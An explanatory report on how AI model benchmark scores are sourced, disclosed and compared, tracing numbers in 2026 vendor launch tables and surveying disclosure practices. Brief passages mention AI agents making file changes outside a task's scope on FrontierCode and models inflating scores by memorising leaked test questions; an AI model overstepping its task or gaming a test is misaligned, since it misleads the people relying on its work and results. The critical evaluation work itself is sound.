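*Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues, 2023) proposes ranking models without filling in missing scores. The method turns the scores on each test into a ranking. If a system has no score on a test, the method treats every place it could have taken as equally likely. It then combines the rankings with a Borda count, in which a system earns one point for every rival it beats.

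In the invented table, A beat C on the easy test, and B wasn't tested on it. B could have beaten both rivals, one or neither, so it gets the average of one point. A gets 1.67 points and C gets 0.33. Over all three tests, B has 4.67 points, A has 3.67 and C has 0.67. This is the same order as in the direct comparisons.

Himmi and colleagues tested the method by deleting scores at random from four collections of language tests. They compared each ranking with the one the same method produced from the complete data. With 5% to 40% of the scores missing, their method's rankings changed considerably less than rankings based on averages of the available scores. The choice of method matters in practice, because the two methods agreed on the best system only 10% of the time on one collection and 52% on another.

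However, vendors don't leave out scores at random. A model that would have come last on a test gets a middling rank if its vendor leaves that test out, so vendors still benefit from selective reporting. The method also ignores the size of each win. This can help when tests use different scales, but it means that a lead of 0.1 points counts the same as a lead of 20.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos predict missing scores from a model's other results. When they hid known scores, half of their predictions were within 4.6 points of the actual score. This is accurate enough to suggest whether a dash in a table is likely to stand for 40% or 80%, but not to rank two models that are two points apart. The predictions may also be too high for scores that vendors chose to withhold, because the method learns only from published scores.

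### Removing two votes out of 57,477

On Chatbot Arena, members of the public see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a ranking. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that removing two of 57,477 votes swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4.

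The researchers estimated how much each vote affected the gap between the two models. They then removed the two most influential votes and recalculated the ranking in full, which confirmed the swap. In both votes, one of the GPT-4 versions had lost to a model ranked below 40th.

This is a test of fragility. Huang and colleagues had all the votes and searched for the most damaging ones to remove. There are about 1.65 billion ways to choose two votes from 57,477, so ordinary data loss would be very unlikely to remove that pair. The result shows that the top two models were almost tied, but it isn't evidence that votes were lost or that anyone tampered with them.

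Other rankings can be fragile in the same way. Removing 17 of 109,892 games was enough to change the top team in a ranking of NBA teams. MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, was much more robust. Changing its top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes (2.7%).

### Checking a table for gaps

A reader can start by finding the denominator, the number of items behind each percentage. It is often in a footnote, but arithmetic can also reveal a problem. On a 500-task benchmark, each task is worth 0.2 points, so a score from one complete run must end in an even digit when given to one decimal place. GPT-5's 74.9% and Claude Opus 4.1's 74.5% both end in odd digits. An odd digit can mean that tasks are missing or that the vendor averaged several runs, and is a good reason to ask which.

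The next step is to calculate the bounds for both models. If A's lowest possible score is higher than B's highest, missing items can't explain A's lead. If the ranges overlap, the published results aren't enough to tell which model would score higher on the full benchmark.

The vendor, or anyone else with the results for each task, can rescore both models on the tasks they share. OpenAI's list of omitted tasks makes this possible for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Based on the published totals alone, Opus 4.1 could have scored anywhere from 73.3% to 78.1% on the 477 tasks OpenAI used, compared with GPT-5's 74.9%. Anthropic's results for the 23 omitted tasks would give the exact score.

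Rescoring two models on only the items they both completed is fair only if the missing results are unrelated to how good the models are. If model B times out on the 20 hardest of 100 tasks, comparing it with model A on the other 80 would hide B's main weakness. B's timeouts should therefore count as failures, provided that A had the same time limit.

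## Surveys of what model reports disclose

Several research teams have reviewed large numbers of reports to see how often developers disclose the details readers need to check a benchmark table.

### How often developers re-run their rivals

Türkoğlu studied technical reports on open-weight language models, whose weights anyone can download. The documentation of Hugging Face's transformers library, a widely used collection of model code, links to 64 suitable reports from 2020 onwards. Türkoğlu drew 40 of them at random, balanced by year.

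In eight of the 40 reports, the developers re-ran the competing models under one evaluation setup. In 22, they took some or all of the baseline scores from elsewhere. Eight reports included an evaluation by a third party. Only one, for Mistral 7B, had both re-run baselines and a third-party evaluation.

The first figure makes the problem look worse than it is. The paper's appendix classes another 20 reports as "mixed", apparently because the developers re-ran some rival models and copied the scores of others. In two reports the developers re-ran none, and in ten they don't say whether they re-ran any. A mixed table can still mislead, because readers can't tell which margins are like-for-like unless the developers label each score as re-run or copied.

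Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, coded the reports independently. They had to support each answer with a quotation, and a script confirmed that the quotation was in the report. A third model, Grok 4.7, settled disagreements. The table shows how often the first two agreed. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Question about the report | Same answer from both coders | Kappa |
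|---|---|---|
| Did the developers re-run the baselines? | 85% | 0.77 |
| Did they copy scores from elsewhere? | 82% | 0.73 |
| Is there a third-party evaluation? | 93% | 0.75 |
| Could an outsider rebuild the training data mixture? | 75% | 0.30 |

The two language models' answers agree well on the first three questions, but no human has checked the coding, and both models can misread a passage in the same way. Sampling error is a smaller worry because the sample includes most of the 64 reports. If the coding is right, developers re-ran the baselines in roughly 12% to 28% of all 64.

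The survey doesn't cover closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. It also leaves out 80 models in the library whose documentation doesn't link to a paper, and which are probably less well documented. Some of the 40 reports come from academic or non-profit groups, so the counts don't describe vendors alone.

Research on satellite-image models suggests how much an imported score can matter. Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) audited 152 academic papers in *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*. They found 252 results that at least two papers reported for the same model, benchmark and type of protocol. Half of these differed by 0.1 points or less between papers, but 47 differed by at least 5 points and 18 by at least 10. On a test of mapping cashew plantations, the model CROMA scored 30.1 in one paper and 62.2 in another, so a developer could roughly halve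 CROMA's reported score by importing the lower number.

The close agreement on most results is only mildly reassuring, since two papers will agree if one copied from the other. The large gaps aren't necessarily errors. Corley and colleagues say that finding out whether they are would require matching the details of each test. They used language models to extract the results, though people checked some of the output.

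### Benchmarks that only one company reports

Readers often can't compare two companies' own figures because the companies report different benchmarks. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded by hand every benchmark in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. The announcements for 112 of the models named at least one benchmark, and together they named 231 different benchmarks. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in a single release.

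When only one developer reports a benchmark, readers can compare its score only with the scores, if any, that it gives for rivals' models. A benchmark that appears in a single release also can't show progress over time, unless the developer tested its older models too.

These percentages count every benchmark equally, so they understate the overlap for the most popular ones. Even for those, the overlap is small. The most popular benchmark, the mathematics test AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of releases. If developers chose benchmarks independently, two random releases would both include it about 22% of the time (0.468 squared). For the tenth most common, MMMLU, which appeared in 24.5% of releases, the figure would be about 6%.

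Developers also categorize the same benchmark differently. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but only 53.7% of the releases that used it presented it as a coding benchmark. Others listed it under categories such as reasoning or agents. Two "reasoning" scores from different companies may therefore measure different skills.

For 36 of the 231 benchmarks, a developer that reported results had also helped create the benchmark. This isn't necessarily a problem. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, which became one of the ten most popular benchmarks in the survey. Benchmarks that a company keeps internal are harder to defend. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites OpenAI's "Expert-SWE (Internal)", for which the company published neither rivals' scores nor a description of how it chose and vetted the tasks.

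Baack and colleagues looked only at press releases and company blogs, so a benchmark that seems unique to one developer may also appear in a competitor's technical report. Their percentages describe the benchmarks companies advertise, which are usually fewer than the ones they run. The data cover a single year, so they can't show whether the overlap between developers' benchmarks is shrinking.

### Settings that nobody wrote down

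Even when several organisations report the same benchmark, they rarely give the settings. *Evaluation Cards* analyses a public collection of about 102,000 results, including 213 for GPT-5 from 19 organisations. Of the GPT-5 results, 202 (95%) lack at least one of two basic settings, the temperature (which controls randomness) and the maximum output length.

Only 27 of the 213 results are first-party, so the 95% figure mostly describes outside evaluators. Vendors disclosed less in a direct comparison. Both a vendor and an outside evaluator had reported results for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. The outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings, and the vendors' records contained 0.0%.

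A rate of exactly zero probably reflects how results enter the collection as well as how vendors write reports. Software that converts a harness's log can copy the settings automatically, while someone who copies a launch table gets only the scores, so a setting could be missing from the collection even if the vendor's technical report includes it.

*Evaluation Cards* reports three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. They range from 84.7%, from the website LLM Stats, to 98.9%, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The difference is 71 problems, far too many to be due to chance. Elsewhere, the paper gives 99.4% for what appears to be the same model, benchmark and source as the 98.9%. Different effort settings might explain both discrepancies, but the paper doesn't trace the cause. A vendor importing a GPT-5 score could cite a real source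 for any of these figures.

In 94 of the 181 cases in the collection where several organisations had reported a score on the same metric, the scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold. Some of these disagreements may be labelling errors. In one example, "Llama 3.2" scores 20.9% on MMLU-Pro according to one organisation and 61.8% according to another. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models. According to the paper, its software can also confuse benchmarks with ambiguous names, which would exaggerate the disagreement.

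Human analysts have found gaps in the vendors' own documents too. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked the chemical and biological safety tests in the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro against a checklist called STREAM. Two analysts scored most of the tests separately, all three authors resolved the disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object.

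Seven of the 23 criteria were not met, even partly, by any of the reports. One of the seven was a detailed description of how the testers got the model to perform at its best. Reed and colleagues chose reports that were unusually detailed for their time, so other reports probably disclosed less. Safety tests are a special case, though, because a vendor may have good reasons to withhold details about biological weapons.

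Their study also shows that disclosing a setting isn't always enough. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which each question had one correct answer. The test's creators later used a harder format, in which the model had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, but readers could not have known that this format might hide a difference between the models.

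Academic papers disclose no more than vendor reports do. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that only 36 of 3,052 academic papers evaluating AI models (1.2%) gave every applicable setting. Of 524 papers on models capable of reasoning, 21.2% stated whether the reasoning mode was on. Missing settings in a vendor's report are therefore weak evidence that the vendor is hiding something.

A model that saw the test questions during training may score well by remembering the answers, and this is especially hard for outsiders to check if the developer doesn't report it. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) examined 41 entries on how developers had trained their language models. The developers gave the amount of training data in 37 entries, but did not adequately report in any of the 41 how far that data overlapped with the tests.

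### Repeating well-documented runs

For *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner and colleagues tested how closely scores match when the settings are public. Stanford's HELM project publishes its test recipes and the models' individual answers. The researchers re-ran three small, older models (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B) on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared their scores with the official ones, question by question. Most of the larger mismatches had an identifiable cause:

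| Benchmark | What differed | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Entity-Matching, all three models | None of the 1,000 questions were the same | A newer version of a data-processing library had put the rows in a different order before HELM drew its sample |
| SyntheticReasoning-Natural, Pythia only | The official answers were empty and scored zero | Each answer began with a line break, which HELM treated as the end of the answer |
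| WikiFact, all three models | About 8% of the scores | Most likely randomness, since the recipe samples answers at random |

Random sampling makes some disagreement unavoidable. If a model has probability p of getting a question right, two independent runs give the same result with probability p² + (1 − p)². For a question with a 10% chance of success, that is 82%, so 92% agreement on WikiFact doesn't indicate a mistake. The two sides also had different numbers of attempts, because the official records kept one answer per question and the new runs kept five.

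The comparison relied on the researchers' shared record format, which gives each question a fingerprint calculated from its text and correct answer. In the Entity-Matching test, both sets of questions used the same ID numbers, so matching by ID would have paired different questions without any warning. None of the fingerprints matched, which showed that the two sets had no questions in common.

A shared format also makes it harder to confuse measures with similar names. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. For Llama-2-7B on the same text, it is 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. If one report used tokens and another used words, the same model would appear better in the first.

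But records only help if people fill them in, and on average across the 31 sources and formats in the collection, only 23% of records include the temperature. The format also doesn't always show why results differ. It showed that Pythia's answers were empty, but the researchers had to search HELM's own files to find out why.

This was close to a best case for repeating a result, with public recipes, downloadable models and one answer per question. A vendor's agent benchmark, with a private harness and hours of tool use, would be much harder to repeat.

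### Thin disclosure is not evidence of wrong scores

The surveys mostly count what documents contain, so Türkoğlu's count of eight out of 40 reports doesn't mean that the other 32 have false margins. An imported score can be accurate, and its source may have used the same protocol. When Gupta and colleagues re-ran Terminal-Bench 2, their results mostly supported the published scores, although many vendors say little about how they run their tests.

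Good disclosure doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. A vendor can disclose that its own model had a search tool and the baseline did not, and the margin between their scores will still be misleading.

None of these surveys tested whether poorly documented scores are less accurate, which would require re-running a sample of well-documented and poorly documented results and comparing the errors. Without such a test, a reader who sees a five-point lead over a baseline of unknown origin should treat the size of the lead as uncertain, but has no basis for subtracting a particular number of points.

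### Proposed rules and their cost

Türkoğlu proposes seven rules for release reports, and the other researchers suggest similar ones. The table lists the rules that matter most for benchmark claims, with a rough judgement of how burdensome each would be for a vendor.

| Rule | Who proposes it | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Label each baseline score as copied or re-run, and give its source or settings | Corley and colleagues; Türkoğlu makes a similar proposal | Very little, if the vendor kept notes |
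| State the number of runs | Türkoğlu; also part of STREAM | Almost nothing; further runs cost extra |
| Re-run the baselines under one setup | Türkoğlu | Computing and staff time; impossible if a rival's model is unavailable |
| Show an example question from each benchmark, including private ones | Part of STREAM | Little, though dangerous content may need redacting |
| Publish an audit of the benchmark, checks for leaked answers and a separate score on any cleaner subset | Ganhotra | Many hours of expert review |
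| Test each new component by training with and without it, or say that nobody did | Türkoğlu | Up to a full training run for the test; one sentence for the admission |

In the remaining rules, Türkoğlu asks developers to make the model available for outside evaluation, disclose the training data and computing power, distinguish new components from borrowed ones, and explain how the model differs from the closest public one.

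The cost of re-running baselines depends mainly on the type of benchmark. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating all 230,000 evaluations in their collection would cost between $4,000 and $370,000, or at most $1.60 each. This is far too low for many current models, because the estimate allows only 32,000 output tokens per evaluation (64 per question on a 500-question test) and leaves out reasoning models and agents. Even at a hundred times the upper estimate, a vendor would pay $8,000 to test five rivals on ten text benchmarks. Fifty runs as expensive as GPT-6 Astra's on ARC-AGI-3 would cost around $1 million.

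The main drawback of the less demanding rules is commercial. Türkoğlu accepts that a claim marked as untested looks weaker than one with no comment, so the first vendor to follow the rules could look worse than competitors that disclose nothing. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) interviewed model developers and found that they give disclosure low priority unless it helps sell the product or satisfies a legal requirement. The interviews covered topics such as training data and environmental impact, but the same incentives probably apply to benchmark settings. Conferences, leaderboard operators and large customers could remove the disadvantage by requiring the same disclosures from every vendor.

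Türkoğlu has no evidence yet that the rules would improve reports, but some of the rules are easy to follow. For example, the Mistral 7B report disclosed the source of its baseline scores in one sentence, which said that the developers had re-run every benchmark with their own evaluation software.

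## Launch tables traced to their sources

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra all came out in the first week of September 2026. Each company published a table comparing its model with rivals. The tables share many benchmarks, so a reader can often trace a number to its source by finding the same number elsewhere and reading how it was measured.

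### Four scores on DeepSWE

In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) compared the four companies' scores for their own models on DeepSWE v1.1, a coding benchmark with 113 tasks.

| Model | Score | Where the score comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 75.4% | Meta's own run, at maximum effort |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | OpenAI's own run, at whichever effort scored highest |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.7% | Google's launch table |
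| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.4% | Anthropic's system card |

Meta's model has the highest score, but the top three are within 1.7 points of each other, less than the standard error of about three points for a score based on four full runs of DeepSWE. Fable 5.1 is about two standard errors behind Gemini, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance. OpenAI also lists two older Anthropic models above it, Fable 5 at 69.9% and Opus 5 at 73.7%. When a company's newest model scores lower than its older ones, that is a reason to check how the test was run.

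Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026), an article on a developer blog, reports that Meta tested its model with mini-swe-agent, the same simple harness that the public DeepSWE leaderboard uses for every model. Meta took its rivals' scores from that leaderboard, which Datacurve, the benchmark's maker, runs. On 4 September the leaderboard had Gemini 3.8 Flash and Opus 5 at 74% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 73%, but no entry for Muse Spark 1.3. The maximum effort setting behind the 75.4% was not yet on sale, because Meta wanted to do more safety testing.

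Meta's 75.4% is probably not the score of one lucky run, unless Meta left out some attempts. No whole number of solved tasks out of 113 gives that score, and two or three full runs can't give it either. Four runs can (341 of 452 attempts), and four is also the number of runs Epoch AI gives for each leaderboard entry.

The tables also disagree slightly about other companies' models. Vellum's copy of Google's DeepSWE results lists Opus 5 at 74.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 73.7%. OpenAI's table lists Opus 5 at 73.7% and Gemini at 73.8%, reversing their order. One attempt out of 452 changes a score by 0.2 points, so the tables differ by only an attempt or two.

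For GPT-5.6 Sol, Google and OpenAI both give 72.7%, while Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* page gives 73.0%. Meta may have copied the leaderboard's rounded 73% and added a zero. Google claims in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* that its model beats "most larger frontier models" on DeepSWE. That fits the published scores, but the lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is only one point.

### Rows with several sources

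Vendors often state a general rule for sourcing their rivals' scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says Anthropic generally took these scores from the other developers' published results or public leaderboards, but ran some tests itself. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), refers readers to a separate methodology page. Marie reports that, according to that page, Google uses the providers' own figures unless it notes otherwise.

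OpenAI's footnotes explain only some of its rivals' scores. Readers can trace most of the others by matching them to scores published elsewhere. The table below does this for two command-line benchmarks, using figures that Anthropic published two days before OpenAI's launch. Terminal-Bench Science is a separate benchmark of scientific tasks.

| Model in OpenAI's table | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Matching source | Terminal-Bench Science | Matching source |
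|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | OpenAI's own result | 64.6% | OpenAI's own result |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | Public leaderboard | 22.4% | Public leaderboard |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | Anthropic, 15 trials per task | 52.6% | Anthropic, 10 trials per task |
| Claude Fable 5 | 44.5% | Public leaderboard, 5 trials | 21.4% | Public leaderboard, 3 trials |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.6% | No match (Anthropic 52.3%, leaderboard 51.8%) | 30.0% | Public leaderboard, 3 trials |
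| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.1% | Google's launch table | – | – |

Eight of the nine baseline scores match an earlier figure to the decimal. Eight coincidences would be very unlikely, though identical numbers don't prove copying. Even the score for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own previous model, matches the public leaderboard.

When Marie looked at the Terminal-Bench 4.0 row, it showed Anthropic's figures of 42.0% for Fable 5 and 52.3% for Opus 5. OpenAI later replaced them with the numbers in the table, which are slightly better for Anthropic.

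Anthropic measured Fable 5.1's 55.8% in its own Claude Code harness at maximum effort and gives a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points. GPT-6 Astra's 2.1-point lead over Fable 5.1 is therefore small, even before allowing for any error in OpenAI's score. Anthropic also tested Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards, which is available only to approved users. It scored 60.9%, three points above GPT-6 Astra.

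Elsewhere in its table, OpenAI does use Mythos results in the Fable columns. It discloses this in a footnote for ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding things on a screen. A reader who skips the footnote would think those scores came from the public model.

According to their notes, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran FrontierCode differently. This benchmark fails a solution if it changes files outside the task's scope. OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to avoid unrelated cleanup and unnecessary test files. Anthropic found that a somewhat similar instruction reduced Fable 5.1's out-of-scope changes, but the scores it published are from runs without one. On the main set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 53.3% to 50.9%. If OpenAI took Fable 5.1's score from Anthropic, only GPT-6 Astra had such an instruction. OpenAI says that the instruction resembles one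 in its Codex product and that it didn't tune the wording for the test.

Anthropic and OpenAI each reported the other's scores on BenchCAD, where a model writes code to reproduce the shape of a machine part. Anthropic tested its own models on a random 1,000 of the benchmark's 17,900 files but took GPT-5.6 Sol's full-set score from OpenAI. OpenAI then put Anthropic's figures in its own table, where Fable 5.1 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 84.3% to 83.3%. Anthropic says scores on its smaller set are usually within one point of those on the full set, so the choice of files could account for the entire lead.

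Vendors sometimes import scores that are higher than their own. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, OpenAI repeated Anthropic's scores of 65.0%, 63.8% and 63.6% for three Claude models, while its own GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2%.

### Opus 5's conflicting scores

The computer-use test OSWorld 2.0 awards partial credit for the steps a model completes. The four companies' tables contain three different partial-credit scores for Claude Opus 5.

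| Table | Opus 5's score | How it was obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75.4% | Anthropic's run on the August 2026 tasks, with later fixes |
| Google | 75.4% | Copied from Anthropic, according to Marie |
| OpenAI | 70.2% | The benchmark authors' run on the tasks that work offline |
| Meta | 68.3% | Maximum effort; the table gives no other details |

Anthropic reported some of the faults in the tasks and grading scripts to the benchmark's authors, then retested its models with the fixes. It warns that the new scores replace its earlier ones and aren't directly comparable with results on older releases of the benchmark. Meta may have used an older release, which would explain its lower figure, but its table doesn't show whether it did.

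The comparison depends on which score is used for Opus 5. In OpenAI's table, GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6%, 2.4 points ahead of Opus 5. With Anthropic's figure of 75.4% for Opus 5, it would be 2.8 points behind. In Meta's table, Muse Spark 1.3 scores 66.9%, 1.4 points behind Opus 5. With Anthropic's figure, it would be 8.5 points behind. Neither substitution would be fair, because the models would have been tested on different versions of the test.

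The gap is even larger on AutomationBench, which tests whether an agent can complete office workflows across many apps. Opus 5 scores 26.9% in Anthropic's table and 50.3% in Meta's. OpenAI also reports 26.9%. Anthropic's figure comes from the benchmark's leaderboard, which uses a private set of tasks. Meta's might come from easier public tasks or a different scoring rule.

Combining the two tables would be a serious mistake. Muse Spark 1.3 is slightly behind Opus 5 in Meta's table, and Opus 5 is behind Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's, so Fable 5.1 would be ahead of Muse Spark if those rankings held on a single set of tasks. A combined table would instead put Muse Spark 18 points ahead, because it scores 49.6% in Meta's table and Fable 5.1 scores 31.4% in Anthropic's.

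A difference in how a model receives its documents can have a similar effect. Fable 5 scored 57.9% on OfficeQA Pro when the software company Databricks, which owns the benchmark, tested it with images of the pages. When Anthropic supplied the text instead, Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, scored 67.1%. Anthropic warns readers about this difference, which is a good reason to check the inputs before copying any score, even the benchmark owner's.

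### Changes to the GPT-6 Astra page

OpenAI published its launch page shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September, took it down, and put it back up later that afternoon with different numbers. Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the page for *Fortune* in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. The last column below comes from a later copy of OpenAI's page.

| Score | First version | After republication | Evening of 4 September | Later copy |
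|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, GPT-6 Astra (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Recent ExploitBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83% |

The hallucination rate comes from an internal OpenAI test. In the first version of the page, GPT-6 Astra's rate was about a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In the republished version it was about a fifth. By the next evening, OpenAI had restored the original figures.

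The ExploitBench change concerns OpenAI's own set of 20 recent software flaws, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0%. Raising GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 5.5% to 11.5% narrowed the new model's lead. OpenAI told Forlini that it might go back to 5.5% because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy, and it later did. However, according to a footnote on the later page, the 5.5% is an artefact of the benchmark's 300-turn limit, which customers using maximum effort wouldn't face. OpenAI disclosed both scores, but neither is clearly the right one for a customer.

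The changes to the FrontierMath scores were smaller than they look. All the percentages fit a test of 41 questions, on which Fable 5.1's score went from 36 correct answers to 32, then 34, then back to 36. GPT-6 Astra's score corresponds to 40 correct answers in every version, so it was always first. But when the page first became widely visible, it showed the version in which Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 was largest.

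Other changes favoured OpenAI's rivals. On HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI ran itself, Fable 5.1 rose from 56.6% to 58.1% and Opus 5 from 54.5% to 56.4%. These increases remained on the later page, as did the higher Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores for Fable 5 and Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra's own Terminal-Bench score rose only from 57.7% to 57.9%. Because most of the changes that helped GPT-6 Astra were temporary and several that helped Anthropic lasted, the pattern is only weak support for the idea that OpenAI set out to make its rivals look worse.

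OpenAI said that "most evaluations have noise within a few percentage points" and that it had made fixes to give its best estimate of each available model's performance. Different research teams calculate the scores and send them to a central team. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are normal because the model version, settings and harness often change in the last days before a launch. He would like companies to explain what changed whenever they revise a score.

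Noise can explain why two runs give different results, but not how OpenAI chose which result to publish. In one case, OpenAI fairly clearly switched from the score at maximum effort to the best score at any effort. GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score was 98.6% in a draft for journalists and 99.9% on the published page.

The hallucination figures are much harder to check. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Forlini that OpenAI's system card has "barely any details" about the test and omits even the number of test items. Without that number, readers can't judge whether the difference between 4.2% and 2% is due to chance. Chance could easily explain it if each run had 200 independent items. With 5,000, the difference would be far too large for chance, and some change in the model, the test or the grading would have to explain it.

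### Is it fair to import a score?

Marie criticizes the September tables but thinks vendors may quote public results. If the vendor names the source and the protocol is the same, a published score can be better than a new test in an unfamiliar or badly tuned setup. Marie objects only when the rivals' scores come from worse conditions than the new model's.

Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, which covers the first Muse Spark model, contains a rule designed to avoid this. Where Meta had both the score a rival reported and one Meta reproduced through the rival's API, it printed the higher. If both scores are equally accurate on average and have independent random errors of 1.5 points, this raises the rival's printed score by about 0.8 points on average. That is a small and sensible bias for a vendor to accept, since it works against the vendor's own model.

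The rule has an exception for coding and agent benchmarks, where Meta used the scores its rivals had reported and ran its own tests only when there were none. The harness often matters most on these benchmarks. Meta also warned that its own agent setup might not suit other companies' models.

Meta was also careful with ScreenSpot-Pro. It left out the score for xAI's Grok 4.2 because it suspected that the model was using a different coordinate system from the one in the test. A blank cell with an explanation is more useful than a number that the vendor has good reason to doubt. When Meta allowed tools, it tried to give each model the kind that helped that model most.

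When a vendor copies a score from a leaderboard, that score reflects the leaderboard's rule for failed runs. On Toolathlon, a test of agents that use many different apps, Claude Sonnet 5 scores 71.6% on the leaderboard and 74.7% in Anthropic's own result. The leaderboard counted eight of the model's 324 runs as failures because the harness had produced no output. Anthropic attributes the difference to these empty runs, but removing them would raise the leaderboard score only to about 73.4%. The remaining gap may be random variation.

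Anthropic's own Toolathlon comparison was also unequal, which probably hurt the new model, Fable 5.1. It ran with its safety filters on, while the older Claude models ran without them. Fable 5.1 scored 77.8% and Opus 5 scored 80.6%. The filters stopped four of Fable 5.1's runs, which counted as failures, and a weaker model completed all or part of another 11. If Fable 5.1 had succeeded in all four stopped runs, its score would have risen by only 1.2 points.

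### Llama 4 Maverick and private testing

Sometimes the vendor's own score belongs to a model that customers can't get. When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, the public voting site previously called Chatbot Arena, which put the model in second place. In its announcement, Meta attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which was not the model people could download.

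LMArena changed its policies and said Meta should have made it clearer that this version had been customised to appeal to voters. The downloadable model ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. Meta replied that it experiments with many custom versions, and its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained its models on test questions. Forlini reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the benchmark results had been "fudged".

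The label on the score was accurate, so a careful reader could have spotted the problem on launch day. But readers couldn't tell how large the effect was until somebody tested the released model. Muse Spark 1.3's DeepSWE score had a milder version of the same problem. Meta labelled it as a maximum-effort result, but customers couldn't use that setting yet.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examines how companies used LMArena before their launches. The researchers found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. Companies could test several variants in private and publish only the score of the one they chose. The researchers also estimated that Google and OpenAI had received 19.2% and 20.4% of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. A company can train its models on this data to suit voters' tastes. Several of the researchers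 worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. They identified the private models partly by asking the models who had made them, which isn't always reliable.

If all 27 variants were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of 5 points, the highest score would be, on average, about 10 points above the true value. Part of the gain from choosing the best-scoring variant may also be real.

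LMArena disputed the paper's conclusions and some of its figures. It argued that every developer could submit models for testing, and that a developer who chose to submit more wasn't treating the others unfairly. It also saw no sense in publishing scores for models the public couldn't use. The first argument is weaker for a small developer with only one model to submit. The second is reasonable, but LMArena could publish the number of variants each company tested, which would let readers account for luck.

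The Llama 4 case and the changes to the GPT-6 Astra page became public because outsiders could compare two versions. They could download the Llama 4 model, and they had archived copies of the Astra page. A company that tests a special version of a closed model, or settles on its numbers before publishing anything, leaves much less evidence. These cases show that such problems occur at large companies, but not how often. Türkoğlu's count of reports with re-run baselines is a better guide to how common imported scores are, though it covers only open-weight models. Matching numbers can show where a score probably came from, but not why the vendor chose it.

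### Fable 5.2 on the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. Anthropic's table in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) lists Fable 5.2 at 41.3% at high effort, and both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at about 21%.

Luck in the choice of projects is unlikely to explain a 20-point lead. The index launched with 240 projects, enough to put the lead at almost five standard errors even without a paired comparison. Differences in effort settings and harnesses could matter much more. To trace the row, a reader needs to know who ran each of the three models, at what effort, and whether the same people judged the work under the same rules. If one organisation ran all three at comparable settings, the lead is strong evidence that Fable 5.2 is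 better at this kind of work. If the two lower scores came from older runs at lower effort, part of the lead could disappear in a rerun.

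## Vendor scores compared with outside measurements

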